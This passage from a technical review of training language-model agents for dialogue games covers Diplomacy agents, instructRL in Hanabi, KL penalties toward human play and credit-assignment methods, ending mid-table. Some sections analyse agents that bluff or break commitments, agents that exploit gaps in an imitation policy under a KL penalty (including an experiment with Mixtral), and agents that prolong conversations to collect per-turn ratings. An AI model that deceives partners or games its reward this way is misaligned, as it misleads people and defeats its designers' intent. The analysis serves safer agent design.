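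A player may control up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so there are far too many combinations to consider at once. DipLLM therefore writes orders one unit at a time, taking into account those it has already written. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, an older imitation agent. The researchers ran piKL on positions from these games, with DipNet as the human-like reference, then split the value of each full set of orders among the individual units. Fine-tuning taught the language model to copy the orders, with more weight on those of higher value. Because the training data already reflects the penalty for departing from human play, DipLLM needs no search when it plays.

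In games among several agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Neither used search, though Cicero normally does. DipLLM still won more than one game in seven against six copies of Cicero with search. Splitting up the orders was essential. Against six copies of DipNet, a model fine-tuned to choose all its orders at once scored 0.8%, while the full method scored 29.4%.

Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, although they had to infer Cicero's figure from its use of computer chips. A language model can therefore reuse piKL's results with much less training data. This does not show that DipLLM cooperates well with people, because it played only against other programs and sent no messages, and the researchers did not measure how well it predicts human moves.

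### When there are no human games to copy

Most new games lack Diplomacy's large archive of human play. Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, replaces the imitation policy with a language model that has read an instruction. At each turn, a program describes the situation in words and asks the model which actions fit the instruction. The answers become a probability for each action, *p*_LLM(*a*). A separate agent then trains on the game score and chooses the action with the highest value of

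$$Q(a)+\lambda\log p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a)$$

This has the same form as Cicero's choice of orders, with the language model's probabilities in place of τ. The researchers also made a version for PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with an ordinary KL penalty. The penalty has the wrong sign in the paper's printed objective, but the loss function below it is correct.

In Say-Select, Bob's instruction was to choose the same number as his partner. With this instruction, all ten training runs reached the obvious code, while ordinary self-play produced arbitrary ones. The language model could not play the game well alone because it could not work out when Bob should stop. It only had to steer the agents towards a convention, and they learned the rest from the game reward.

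The harder test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other limited hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards in order. Experienced players often use a colour hint to mean "play this card" and a number hint to mean "keep this card", but the opposite convention works just as well. Agents trained with an instruction for one convention or the other learned different styles, and they scored about as well with copies of themselves as agents trained without instructions.

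Ten people each played three games: one with an ordinary self-play agent, one with an instructRL agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with an instructRL agent after reading its instruction. The maximum score is 25.

| Agent | Average score | Games that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| instructRL, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
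| instructRL, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

Training the agent to follow a reasonable convention helped people only when they were told which one it was using. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and players also found the agent easier to understand and trust when they had read its instruction. A developer could easily apply this by showing human partners a short description of how the agent plays.

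Unlike human records, this method lets the developer use an instruction to request behaviour that people approve of, even if few players behave that way. But the language model may misunderstand the instruction. The agents also chose only from a short list of moves, and Hu and Sadigh did not test whether an instruction can guide free conversation in the same way.

### Human-like play can include lying

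An imitation policy copies what people do, including behaviour nobody would approve of. Suppose people in some position bluff 60% of the time, and a bluff and an honest message have the same expected score. An agent penalised for departing from human play will also bluff 60% of the time, whatever the value of λ. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero did to them, so making Cicero more human-like in that respect would have made it less reliable.

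An agent can play like a human and still be an unappealing partner, even if it doesn't lie. One of the experts who reviewed Diplodocus judged Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four agents but also the one they would least like to work with, because it seemed to care only about its own position.

A developer can remove some unwanted behaviour from the human data before training the imitation policy. If deception is part of the game, however, removing all of it would make the agent worse at predicting other players. It is then better to use two imitation policies, one that predicts other players and includes their lies, and one that restrains the agent and can leave out conduct the developer does not want. Diplodocus and Cicero already use different λ values for these two purposes, so using different policies as well would be a small change.

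### A small KL can still permit strange behaviour

The penalty also depends on how accurately the imitation policy predicts what people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. An imitation policy is trained on a limited number of games. In an unfamiliar situation, those games can't establish that people would avoid a particular action, so a policy that accounts for this uncertainty gives the action some probability. The agent can then choose it and incur only a small penalty.

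Keeping an agent close to a good imitation of human play doesn't guarantee that it stays close to how people actually play. Suppose no person would ever threaten a partner outside the game, but the imitation policy gives such a threat a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the imitation policy exactly also makes the threat 0.1% of the time. Its KL penalty is zero, but its KL divergence from real people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

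Long conversations make the problem worse when the strange behaviour is simple. In another invented case, the imitation policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a player who answers every message with "ok". Once the player has done this a few times, the policy gives a high probability to another "ok". An agent that does it for a whole conversation has a total KL of about log 1,000, or 6.9, nearly all of it from the first few messages. Over 50 messages, that averages 0.14 per message. The agent that bluffed 86% of the time at λ = 0.1 had a KL of 1.58 for a single choice, so five such choices add up to more than the whole "ok" conversation. If a faulty reward favours short answers, the penalty may not stop the agent from answering this way.

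Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator that gives weight to every possible computer program, and more to shorter ones. After a simple event that has never happened before, some policy can get close to the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The bound on that divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are, and it does not grow with the agent's remaining lifetime. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

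No real language model is an ideal imitator, and the researchers say that current systems are too weak to show this failure in its exact form. They found a milder version when they trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the behaviour of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The model still gave simple behaviour some probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The theory is therefore a reason to check for the problem, but it does not show how often the problem will occur in games.

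They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, instead of giving every possibility some probability. This avoids the problem in theory, but nobody has a practical version to test yet. Increasing λ is a partial remedy, but the mathematical guarantee for piKL is weak. Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL eventually stays below the largest possible reward divided by λ. With rewards up to 1 and λ at 0.5, the limit is 2. In the example with two messages, that limit would allow the agent to bluff 90% of the time, although the formula gives only 20%.

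The design of the Diplomacy agents gives them some protection. Diplodocus chooses from a short list of likely orders, and the game reward never trains Cicero's language model. An agent that trains its language model directly on game results has neither protection. Its developer should record the KL of each message as well as the total KL, read the messages with the highest values, and set separate limits on anything the agent must never say.

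## Dividing a final result among dialogue turns

An agent may write twenty messages before it learns whether it won. The result doesn't show which messages helped, and it also depends on what the other players did. Credit assignment means deciding how much each turn contributed. Most credit assignment methods for language models come from work on web search, online shopping and puzzles, so developers have to check which of their assumptions still hold in games with dialogue.

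### One number for the whole conversation

The simplest method gives every turn in a game the same advantage. Suppose an agent plays four games from the same starting point, winning the first two and losing the last two. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the group's average and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO therefore gives the four games advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every turn gets its game's advantage. If the agent asked a good question in the third game and then lost through a careless concession, training makes both the question and the concession less likely.

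Such errors cancel over many games, because good questions appear more often in games the agent wins, but this can take a long time. Suppose the agent asks the question in half its games, and wins 60% of the games where it asks and 40% of the others. The question's advantage averages +0.2 but varies by about 1 from game to game. It therefore takes about 100 games with the question for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the question only raises the win rate from 49% to 51%, it takes about 10,000.

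Longer tasks make this worse. In *AgentOPSD*, Li (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and compared task types that need different numbers of turns. The success rate fell by 2.91 percentage points for each extra turn with GRPO, and by 0.54 with Li's method, which gives turns different weights. These estimates are rough because they come from only six task types.

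Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, found that GRPO training collapsed in all their runs on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It also collapsed on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, when the model reasoned at length. On WebShop, they tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more varied tasks in each batch. More varied tasks delayed the collapse, but none of the changes prevented it. They attribute the collapse to the uniform advantage and the noise in estimating it. But collapse isn't inevitable, since Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, trained a different model with GRPO on a visual version of Sokoban, and it solved 61% of the puzzles when it received rewards along the way and 29% when it didn't.

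The self-play system SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each role, to correct for the luck of drawing a stronger one. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, give its formula as

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

where *R* is the result for the player in role *p* of game *G*, and *b* is the average result in that role. In the Werewolf tests that the village won 73.4% of the time, a villager would get +0.27 for a win and −0.73 for a loss, and a werewolf +0.73 and −0.27. Drawing the stronger role no longer earns credit, but all of a player's turns still share one number.

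When players share a reward, it is also hard to tell how much credit each one deserves. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model plays every participant in a group conversation, and the reward can be the whole group's satisfaction. A participant who contributed nothing would then get as much credit as one who settled an argument.

### Counting only what comes after a message

Researchers separate the turns by describing a conversation as a turn-level decision process. The state *s*ₜ is everything the agent can see before turn *t*, the action *a*ₜ is its whole message, and *r*ₜ is any reward for that turn. The next state adds the message and the replies to it.

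Many training programs treat each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each message, as a separate action. Ten messages of 60 tokens then count as 600 actions, although the partner replies only ten times. This matters when training discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step. At γ = 0.99, a final result keeps 91% of its weight at the first of ten turns, but only 0.2% at the first of 600 tokens. Li and colleagues had to fix γ at 1 when they used tokens as actions.

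A message cannot change rewards that the agent has already received. The first improvement is therefore to credit each turn with the return, which is the sum of rewards from that turn onward:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

Suppose a reader rates three messages −1, 0 and 0.5, and the agent then wins a game worth 1. The total is 0.5, and the simplest method would base every turn's advantage on that total. If each turn's return instead includes only the rewards from that turn onward, the returns with γ = 1 are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the penalty for the first message no longer affects the second and third. Dropping the earlier rewards reduces noise without introducing bias and requires nothing extra.

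When the final result is the only reward, a turn's return does not show how much that turn contributed to the result. With a discount factor γ of 1, every turn has the same return. A lower γ gives the turns different returns, but only according to their position. Suppose an Avalon player reveals on turn 2 that it is Merlin, and loses the game after turn 10. At γ = 0.95, turn 2 gets only 66% as much blame as turn 10, even though turn 10 may have been harmless.

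### Predicting the result partway through

A critic, or learned value function, is a second model that predicts the agent's final result from the conversation so far. *V*(*s*) is the expected return from a state if the agent continues to play as it does now. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after it sends message *a* in that state. The advantage of the message is the difference:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

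With only *V*, training can estimate the advantage from how the prediction changes between one turn and the next. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, first calculates that change and then adds a share of the changes that follow:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of the later changes to include. It is unrelated to the λ in earlier formulas. In this invented game, γ is 1, and the agent asks a useful question, makes a careless concession and loses.

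| Turn | Predicted chance of winning before the turn | Prediction or result afterwards | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.9 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful question | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.20 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| 2. Careless concession | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| 3. Ordinary remark | 0.2 | 0 (lost) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0, the question gets credit even though the agent lost, but that credit depends entirely on the critic. If the critic wrongly predicts that questions don't help, playing more games under the same critic won't correct the error. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual result minus the prediction. An inaccurate critic then adds noise but no bias, and the good question is discouraged in this game and encouraged in others. Intermediate values trade some of the bias for noise.

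Li and colleagues' Turn-PPO uses these formulas with one prediction per turn and gives the resulting advantage to every token in the message. It clips a message's contribution if an update would change the probability of the whole message too much. The table compares average rewards. "Token PPO" is the same training method, but it treats each token as an action.

| Task and model | Turn-PPO | Token PPO | GRPO |
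|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | 0.55 | 0.54 | Collapsed |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.29 | 1.93 | Collapsed |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.74 | 2.90 | Collapsed |

On WebShop, most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse, since treating whole turns as actions added at most 0.03. The gain on Sokoban was larger. Of the γ and λ values tested on WebShop, Turn-PPO worked best with γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9. With those values, the good question in the invented game would still have got a negative advantage. The critic also needed a learning rate five to ten times that of the agent, and small changes to either rate could ruin training.

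In a negotiation, unlike on a shopping site, the state after a turn includes a partner's reply, so a fair offer gets a negative advantage if the partner happens to be in a bad mood. The advantage estimate is correct on average, but averaging out differences in mood can take many partners.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic for *Q* as well, which reduces this noise. *Q* predicts the result before the partner answers, so it learns an average over the replies that the message tends to get. ArCHer works at two levels. For complete messages, it trains the two predictions by minimising

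$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where *s*′ is the next state and the bars mark slowly updated copies, which keep the two predictions from chasing each other. In the second expression, *a* is a new message from the current agent. At the level of tokens, the agent then trains as if each message were a separate task, with *Q* − *V* as the reward for finishing it.

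The critic can learn from old conversations, whereas standard PPO discards them after each update. This helps when conversations are hard to collect. In Twenty Questions, the agent must identify one of 157 words from yes-or-no answers. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. ArCHer's final results were also better than those of the other methods on four of the five tasks and tied on the simplest. Its agents were mostly GPT-2 models with about 100 million parameters, so the hundredfold reduction in samples may not carry over to current models.

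Zhou and colleagues also prove that the worst-case bound on the critic's squared error is smaller for whole messages than for tokens. With up to 64 tokens per message and γ at 0.95, the token bound is about 7.6 times the message bound. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be closer together.

ArCHer trains the agent on a critic's estimates, so the agent may learn to send messages for which those estimates are too high. Playing new games can correct these errors, but training on a fixed set of recorded games can't. Trained only on recorded Twenty Questions games, a cautious version of ArCHer that stayed close to the recorded messages scored −14.1, while plain imitation scored −16.8. A version that maximized the critic's estimates without that restraint scored −20, the worst possible score. A developer with an archive of human games should therefore keep the agent's messages close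 to those in the archive while it learns from a critic, at least until it can play new games.

### Separating a message from its words

Turn-level credit assigns a single value to a whole message, but one phrase can spoil an otherwise good message. An Avalon player might make a sound argument about who is lying and add a detail that only Merlin could know. Ideally, training would discourage revealing the detail without discouraging the argument.

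VETTA, Chen and colleagues' method, trains one critic with two outputs. The first predicts the result before each message, and the second predicts it before each token. Each output produces its own advantage estimates. The method then subtracts the message's average token advantage from each token's advantage, and adds what remains to the advantage of the turn:

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

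Here *k* is the turn, *j* is the token's position in the message, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Say a message has a turn advantage of 0.4, and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which average 0.2. With α at 1, the tokens get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which still average 0.4. The token estimates change how credit is spread within the message but not how much the message gets.

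The subtraction was important. On WebShop, the full formula reached 72.8% success, while adding the two advantages directly reached 55.0%. The best version with only one kind of advantage, which was turn-level and had its own critic, reached 68.0%. On larger models, the full formula had a smaller lead over the best alternative, with 95.5% against 94.3% on ALFWorld and 76.0% against 75.2% on WebShop.

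The smaller differences are uncertain because Chen and colleagues repeated the tests of their trained agents but not the training. They also used a different α for different tasks, from 0.25 to 3. Their critic kept only the first two of the original model's 28 layers, which cut the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Success rates were higher than with all 28 layers. It is unclear whether two layers would be enough to judge a bluff.

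### Playing on from the same turn

A developer can avoid relying on a critic by branching, which means running rollouts from several messages at the same point in a conversation. The difference between the messages' average results estimates how much the choice of message mattered. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, this estimate is unbiased when every branch starts from the same full state, including anything hidden, and continues under the same rules and policies.

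A developer can restore the conversation, the private values and the partner's instructions if the partner is simulated. This is impossible with a person, who can't forget what was already said. Even a simulated partner may have private notes from earlier turns that the visible transcript doesn't contain.

Zhang proves that the text and the result alone may not even be enough to tell whether a message helped or hurt. To apply the argument to negotiation, suppose a player presses half of its partners hard and treats the others gently, based on something it noticed that isn't in the transcript, and always gets a deal. If pressing would have worked on everyone, but gentleness only on those who received it, pressing raises the chance of a deal by 50 percentage points. If gentleness would have worked on everyone, but pressing only on those who were pressed, pressing lowers the chance by 50 points.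 The records are identical in both cases. This is a particular risk with archives of human games, because people react to things that nobody wrote down.

Branching also takes a lot of computation. If two messages have true chances of winning of 60% and 40%, and each is played out to five endings, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.31, which is larger than the true difference of 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 48 endings per message.

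Branching at every turn requires far more complete conversations. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO that compares *G* messages at each turn except the last. A conversation of *K* turns then needs *G*ᴷ⁻¹ complete versions, which is 256 for *G* = 4 and *K* = 5, and about 134 million for *G* = 8 and *K* = 10. All versions must also have the same number of turns, which rarely suits a negotiation.

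On a task with only two turns, one search and one answer, MT-GRPO gave the exact answer 50% of the time, compared with 33% for GRPO with the same rewards added together at the end. GRPO with a reward only for the answer stopped using the search tool and scored zero. These results are strong evidence for rewarding the search step. However, branching takes no extra computation on this task, so the results are little evidence about conversations long enough for branching to take a lot of it.

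In a dialogue game, branching is most practical for checking a method that needs less computation, such as a critic. A developer can pick 20 turns to which the critic gave high or low advantages, play 50 endings from each of two alternative messages at each turn, and see whether the critic was right. This takes 2,000 partial games, but they are played only once instead of at every update.

AgentOPSD divides the result without a critic or branches. It measures how much more likely the agent would have been to write a message if given written advice on the task, and raises or lowers that turn's share of the game's advantage accordingly. On ALFWorld, it reached 89.1% success, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. But the adjustment never changes the advantage's sign, so training still discourages a good message in a lost game, though less strongly. Developers can also divide the credit after the game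 using a language-model judge or Shapley values, or use votes and similar events as rewards during the game.

### A rating for each turn and a result at the end

A reader or reward model might give every message a preference rating, while the game gives one score at the end. Wei and colleagues distinguish three ways to arrange such rewards. For example, a conversation might have three turns rated 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, followed by a win worth 1.

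| Layout | Rewards at turns 1, 2 and 3 | Returns at turns 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal: the result only | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Delayed: everything added up at the end | 0, 0, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Per turn: each rating when it arises | 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.3, 1.5 |

The delayed and per-turn layouts give the same total reward, so they favour the same policy in the long run, but they differ in how easily the agent can learn it. In the delayed layout, a poor rating for the first message also lowers the credit given to the third. The terminal layout leaves out the ratings, so it trains the agent towards a different goal.

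Wei and colleagues compared the per-turn and terminal layouts on agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. A language model rated each search. With PPO, agents trained with the per-turn layout answered 44.7% of questions correctly on average over seven question sets, against 43.2% with the terminal layout. Their training was also steadier, and almost all their answers had the right format.

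In another test, they split the conversations into separate turns and trained on each turn alone, with its own reward. Average accuracy was only 29.3%, and the agents often scored well on the intermediate rewards but badly on the final answer. A negotiator trained this way might write agreeable messages but neglect the deal. The advantage of each message should therefore include later rewards, even when the message has a rating of its own.

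The closest test to conversation with a person comes from emotional support. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models to talk with a simulated user in distress. After every reply, a judge model updates three numbers that describe how much support of different kinds the user still needs. The distance φ from this point to zero measures the remaining need, and the reward is how much a reply reduces it:

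$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t$$

If the distance goes from 10 to 8, then 9, then 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4. With γ at 1, the returns are 5, 3 and 4. The second reply upset the user but came before a large improvement, so its return is positive.

MICA then compares the two quantities with different averages. It compares each return with the returns at the same turn number in other conversations from the same starting point, because returns changed systematically over the course of a conversation. Immediate rewards showed no such trend, so MICA compares each one with those from all turns in the group. The final advantage is a weighted average of the two standardised scores:

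$$A=\alpha\,\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose returns and immediate rewards at turn 2 each average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The upsetting reply has a normalized return of +1 and a normalized immediate reward of −1, so its advantage is zero when α is 0.5.

This method needs no critic or branches, but it needs a judge that can track the user's state at each turn. Its comparisons are also noisy, because two conversations may be in very different positions by turn 5, and a reply sent from an easy position gets a high return whatever its content. The second term adds a bias by counting immediate approval again when the return already includes it. In a game, this would favour a pleasant message over a demand that leads to a better result three turns later.

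On EMPA, a test of long supportive conversations, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 68.9 before training and 73.6 after GRPO. Another method that used the per-turn rewards without MICA's mixture reached 78.3, and MICA reached 84.2. These averages over three runs suggest that both the rewards and the mixture helped. But the training environment was adapted from EMPA, and the model gained less than two points on two tests that did not use long supportive conversations. The users were simulated, and no participant had a competing goal.

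### When it pays to keep talking

Adding a rating to every turn can reward the agent for the length of the conversation. If each message earns 0.5 for politeness, six turns add up to 3, and a win is worth only 1. The agent can finish quickly, drag out the talk and lose, or drag it out and win:

| Conversation | Ratings | Game result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins after two turns | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
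| Loses after six turns | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Wins after six turns | 3.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

The agent learns to prolong the conversation, even at the risk of losing. Comparing conversations within a group doesn't help, since the long ones score above the group's average. Discounting barely helps. At γ = 0.95, the six ratings alone are still worth 2.65 at the start of the conversation, while the quick win is worth 1.93 in total.

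One remedy is to keep the ratings small. In a game with at most ten turns and ratings from 0 to 1, multiplying each rating by less than 0.1 ensures that all of them together are worth less than a win. The ratings then influence the agent's choice only a little. Wei and colleagues similarly gave their Sokoban agent 10 points for solving the puzzle and at most 2.5 in bonuses over its three turns.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each rating can create the opposite problem. If an ordinary message earns −0.2, the agent gains by ending the conversation early. This incentive is intentional in Twenty Questions, where the agent loses 1 point for every turn without a correct guess, because a good player should finish quickly. In a negotiation, the same penalty would encourage the agent to accept the first offer.

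### Rewards that cancel along the conversation

Potential-based shaping gives the agent feedback at every turn without paying it for extra turns. The developer chooses a potential, Φ(*s*), that scores how promising a state looks. The agent's extra reward for a turn is the change in that score:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over a conversation of *T* turns, everything in between cancels:

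$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}F_t=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential is zero once the game is over, only −Φ(*s*₁) is left. For example, if the potential starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7, falls to 0.6 and becomes 0 when the game ends, then with γ at 1 the extra rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.6, which add up to −0.5. A conversation of any length with the same starting potential would have the same total. Nothing the agent says can change this total, so the policy that was best for the game result is still best.

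The guarantee has conditions. The potential can depend on the state but not on the message the agent is about to choose. If a judge supplies the potential, the developer has to save the judge's score for each state and use the same number when the game enters and leaves that state, because a second request might give a different one. The potential has to be zero at every ending, including walk-outs and games that reach the turn limit. The shaping has to use the same discount as the rest of the training. The developer also has to add the extra rewards to the game reward before any normalisation, since rescaling each turn separately stops them from cancelling. If these conditions are met, the guarantee holds whatever the other players do, because the sum of the extra rewards stays the same.

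Because of this neutrality, if an agent earns the most points by lying, potential-based shaping leaves lying as the best policy. Shaping can help the agent learn to win sooner, but it cannot encode a preference that the agent should follow even when doing so loses points.

To express a preference, the developer can deliberately break the condition about endings and let the conversation keep its final potential. If the potential is a reader's rating of the whole conversation so far, starting at 0, and γ is 1, the agent's extra rewards add up to the final rating. An agent whose conversation ends with a rating of 0.5 earns an extra 0.5 whether it took two turns or six, so a win worth 1 still counts for more. The total is the ordinary weighted sum of game score and preference score, but the agent also learns at each turn what raised or lowered the rating.

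MICA's reward works in almost the same way. Its undiscounted rewards add up to the total fall in distance, so keeping the user talking earns no reward unless the user's needs diminish. However, the separate normalisation means that the cancellation is no longer exact.

When only the whole conversation is rated, an agent can insult its partner, apologise and end with the same rating as if it had been polite throughout. If an insult or a lie should count even after an apology, it needs a separate penalty that later turns cannot cancel.

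### Which methods researchers have tried in dialogue

Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the agent deals with a website, a puzzle or a search engine:

| Method | Tasks in the tests | Who replies to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-PPO | Shopping, Sokoban | A program |
| VETTA | Household tasks, shopping, Sokoban, science tasks | A program |
| Wei and colleagues' per-turn rewards | Wikipedia search, Sokoban | A program |
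| AgentOPSD | Household tasks | A program |
| ArCHer | Twenty Questions, Guess My City, a detective story, shopping | A simulated answerer in the two guessing games, otherwise a program |
| MICA | Emotional support | A simulated user |

Only ArCHer's guessing games combine dialogue with a game result, and in those the other speaker just answers questions and doesn't bargain, bluff or remember a broken promise. The other player's choices are the main source of noise in a negotiation, so good results on a shopping site don't show that a critic can handle that noise.

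*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) includes a resource negotiation and a game in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. Its comparison methods include SPIRAL as well as MARS, which is a version of GRPO that estimates advantages for each turn and normalises them by role. Researchers can therefore run turn-level training on adversarial dialogue, although these agents learned through self-play, which can teach habits that fail with people.

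Zhang's survey covers 56 methods whose main purpose is credit assignment, and only four of them are for systems with more than one agent.

Until there is better evidence, a developer of a dialogue game could start with per-role averages and returns from the current turn onward, which take little compute and add little risk. If training is slow or unstable, the developer could then try a turn-level critic. The critic should be trained with several kinds of partner, because a critic trained only with copies of the agent will predict how those copies respond, and the agent will learn to write messages that work on them.

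## Scoring each utterance after the conversation has ended

A language model can read the finished transcript and judge which messages led to the result. Unlike a critic, which has to judge a message before the outcome is known, the model can use the partner's reply to each message, and it needs no simulated endings. But its explanation of why a negotiation succeeded can be wrong even when it is convincing.

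*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) built a training method on such accounts and tested it in SOTOPIA, where a judge's score for goal completion replaces a game result. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the method but replaced the judge's account with a calculation from game theory.

### From one score to a reward for each utterance

SOTOPIA-RL turns a finished conversation into training rewards as follows:

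1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios and scores each finished conversation for goal completion, relationship and knowledge gained.
2. For each of these scales separately, GPT-4o rereads the whole conversation and rates how much each of a character's utterances mattered, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant effect. The ratings become shares between 0 and 1, which need not add up to 1.
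3. A program multiplies each share by the conversation's score on that scale.
4. It puts the three products on a common scale and averages them.
5. A reward model learns to predict this average from the utterance and the conversation before it.
6. The agent first imitates GPT-4o's conversations, then trains with GRPO on the reward model's scores, one turn at a time.

The fourth step is the paper's third equation. With *r*ₜ,d for the product of share and score for utterance *t* on scale *d*, the reward is

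$$r_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\gamma_d\,\frac{r_{t,d}-\min(r_{\cdot,d})}{\max(r_{\cdot,d})-\min(r_{\cdot,d})}$$

Here *N* is the number of scales and γ_d is the weight of each scale, not a discount factor. SOTOPIA-RL uses three scales and sets every weight to 1, so this is a weighted sum with equal weights. The fourth equation is the error that the reward model *R*_ψ learns to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[(R_\psi(s_t,a_t)-r_t)^2\big]$$

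where *s*ₜ is the conversation so far and *a*ₜ is the utterance.

Suppose an agent sells a chair. The conversation scores 9 for goal completion, 3 for relationship and 6 for knowledge. Across the training set, the products range from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge and from −5 to 5 for relationship. The table lists the scales in the order goal, relationship, knowledge. All the numbers are invented.

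| Utterance | Shares | Share × score | Rescaled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what the buyer needs the chair for | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 2. Offers it for $90 with free delivery | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 9, 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 3. Says goodbye | 0, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.20 |

On the goal scale alone, the offer earns three times as much as the question. After averaging, the two earn nearly the same.

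The minimum and maximum have to come from the whole training set, as they do in SOTOPIA-RL. If the program took them from this conversation alone, the goal products 3, 9 and 0 would become 1/3, 1 and 0. If the sale had gone badly and scored only 3, the products would be 1, 3 and 0, which also become 1/3, 1 and 0. The goal score cancels out, so the best line in a failed negotiation would get the same score as the best line in a successful one. With the range of the whole set, the products from the failed sale become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.

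Even with the right range, the formula cannot score an utterance that ruins a deal below a harmless goodbye, which gets 0, because goal scores and shares are never negative. A developer who applies the method to a game with wins and losses could score a loss as −1 and ask the judge which utterances contributed to the result, whether it was a win or a loss. A decisive mistake would then get −1 and a harmless remark would get 0.

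The judge is given the whole conversation, including how it ended, but the reward model is given only the utterance and what came before it. Because the reward model is trained to minimize squared error, it learns to predict the average label. If similar offers in similar conversations were scored 0.9 when the buyer agreed and 0.3 when the buyer refused, and both outcomes were equally common, it predicts 0.6. This averages out the effect of luck on the labels, but not the judge's systematic mistakes.

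During the final training, the agent generates 16 candidate replies to the same conversation history, and the reward model scores them. No partner responds to these replies, so training takes only about 24 hours on eight GPUs, but it never shows how a partner would react to a new kind of message. It relies instead on the reward model, which was trained on conversations between two copies of GPT-4o.

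### What the shares added

Yu and colleagues used SOTOPIA-RL to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and tested it with GPT-4o as both conversation partner and judge. On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, the trained model averaged 7.17 out of 10 for goal completion, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o and 6.87 for the best of four rival training methods. AMPO, a method that makes the agent reason before it speaks, scored 7.50 on these scenarios but used more than 640 tokens per utterance. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the SOTOPIA-RL model averaged 8.31, slightly below one of the four rival methods (8.41) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42).

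Elsewhere, the paper gives 7.39 instead of 7.17 for what appears to be the same test, so a difference of 0.2 between two methods means little.

To test whether each utterance's share of the score matters, Yu and colleagues trained agents on the goal score alone and varied only how they assigned it to utterances. In this test and the next, the agents' partner was the imitation-trained model, which is easier to deal with than GPT-4o.

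| Reward for each utterance | Goal completion, hard set |
|---|---|
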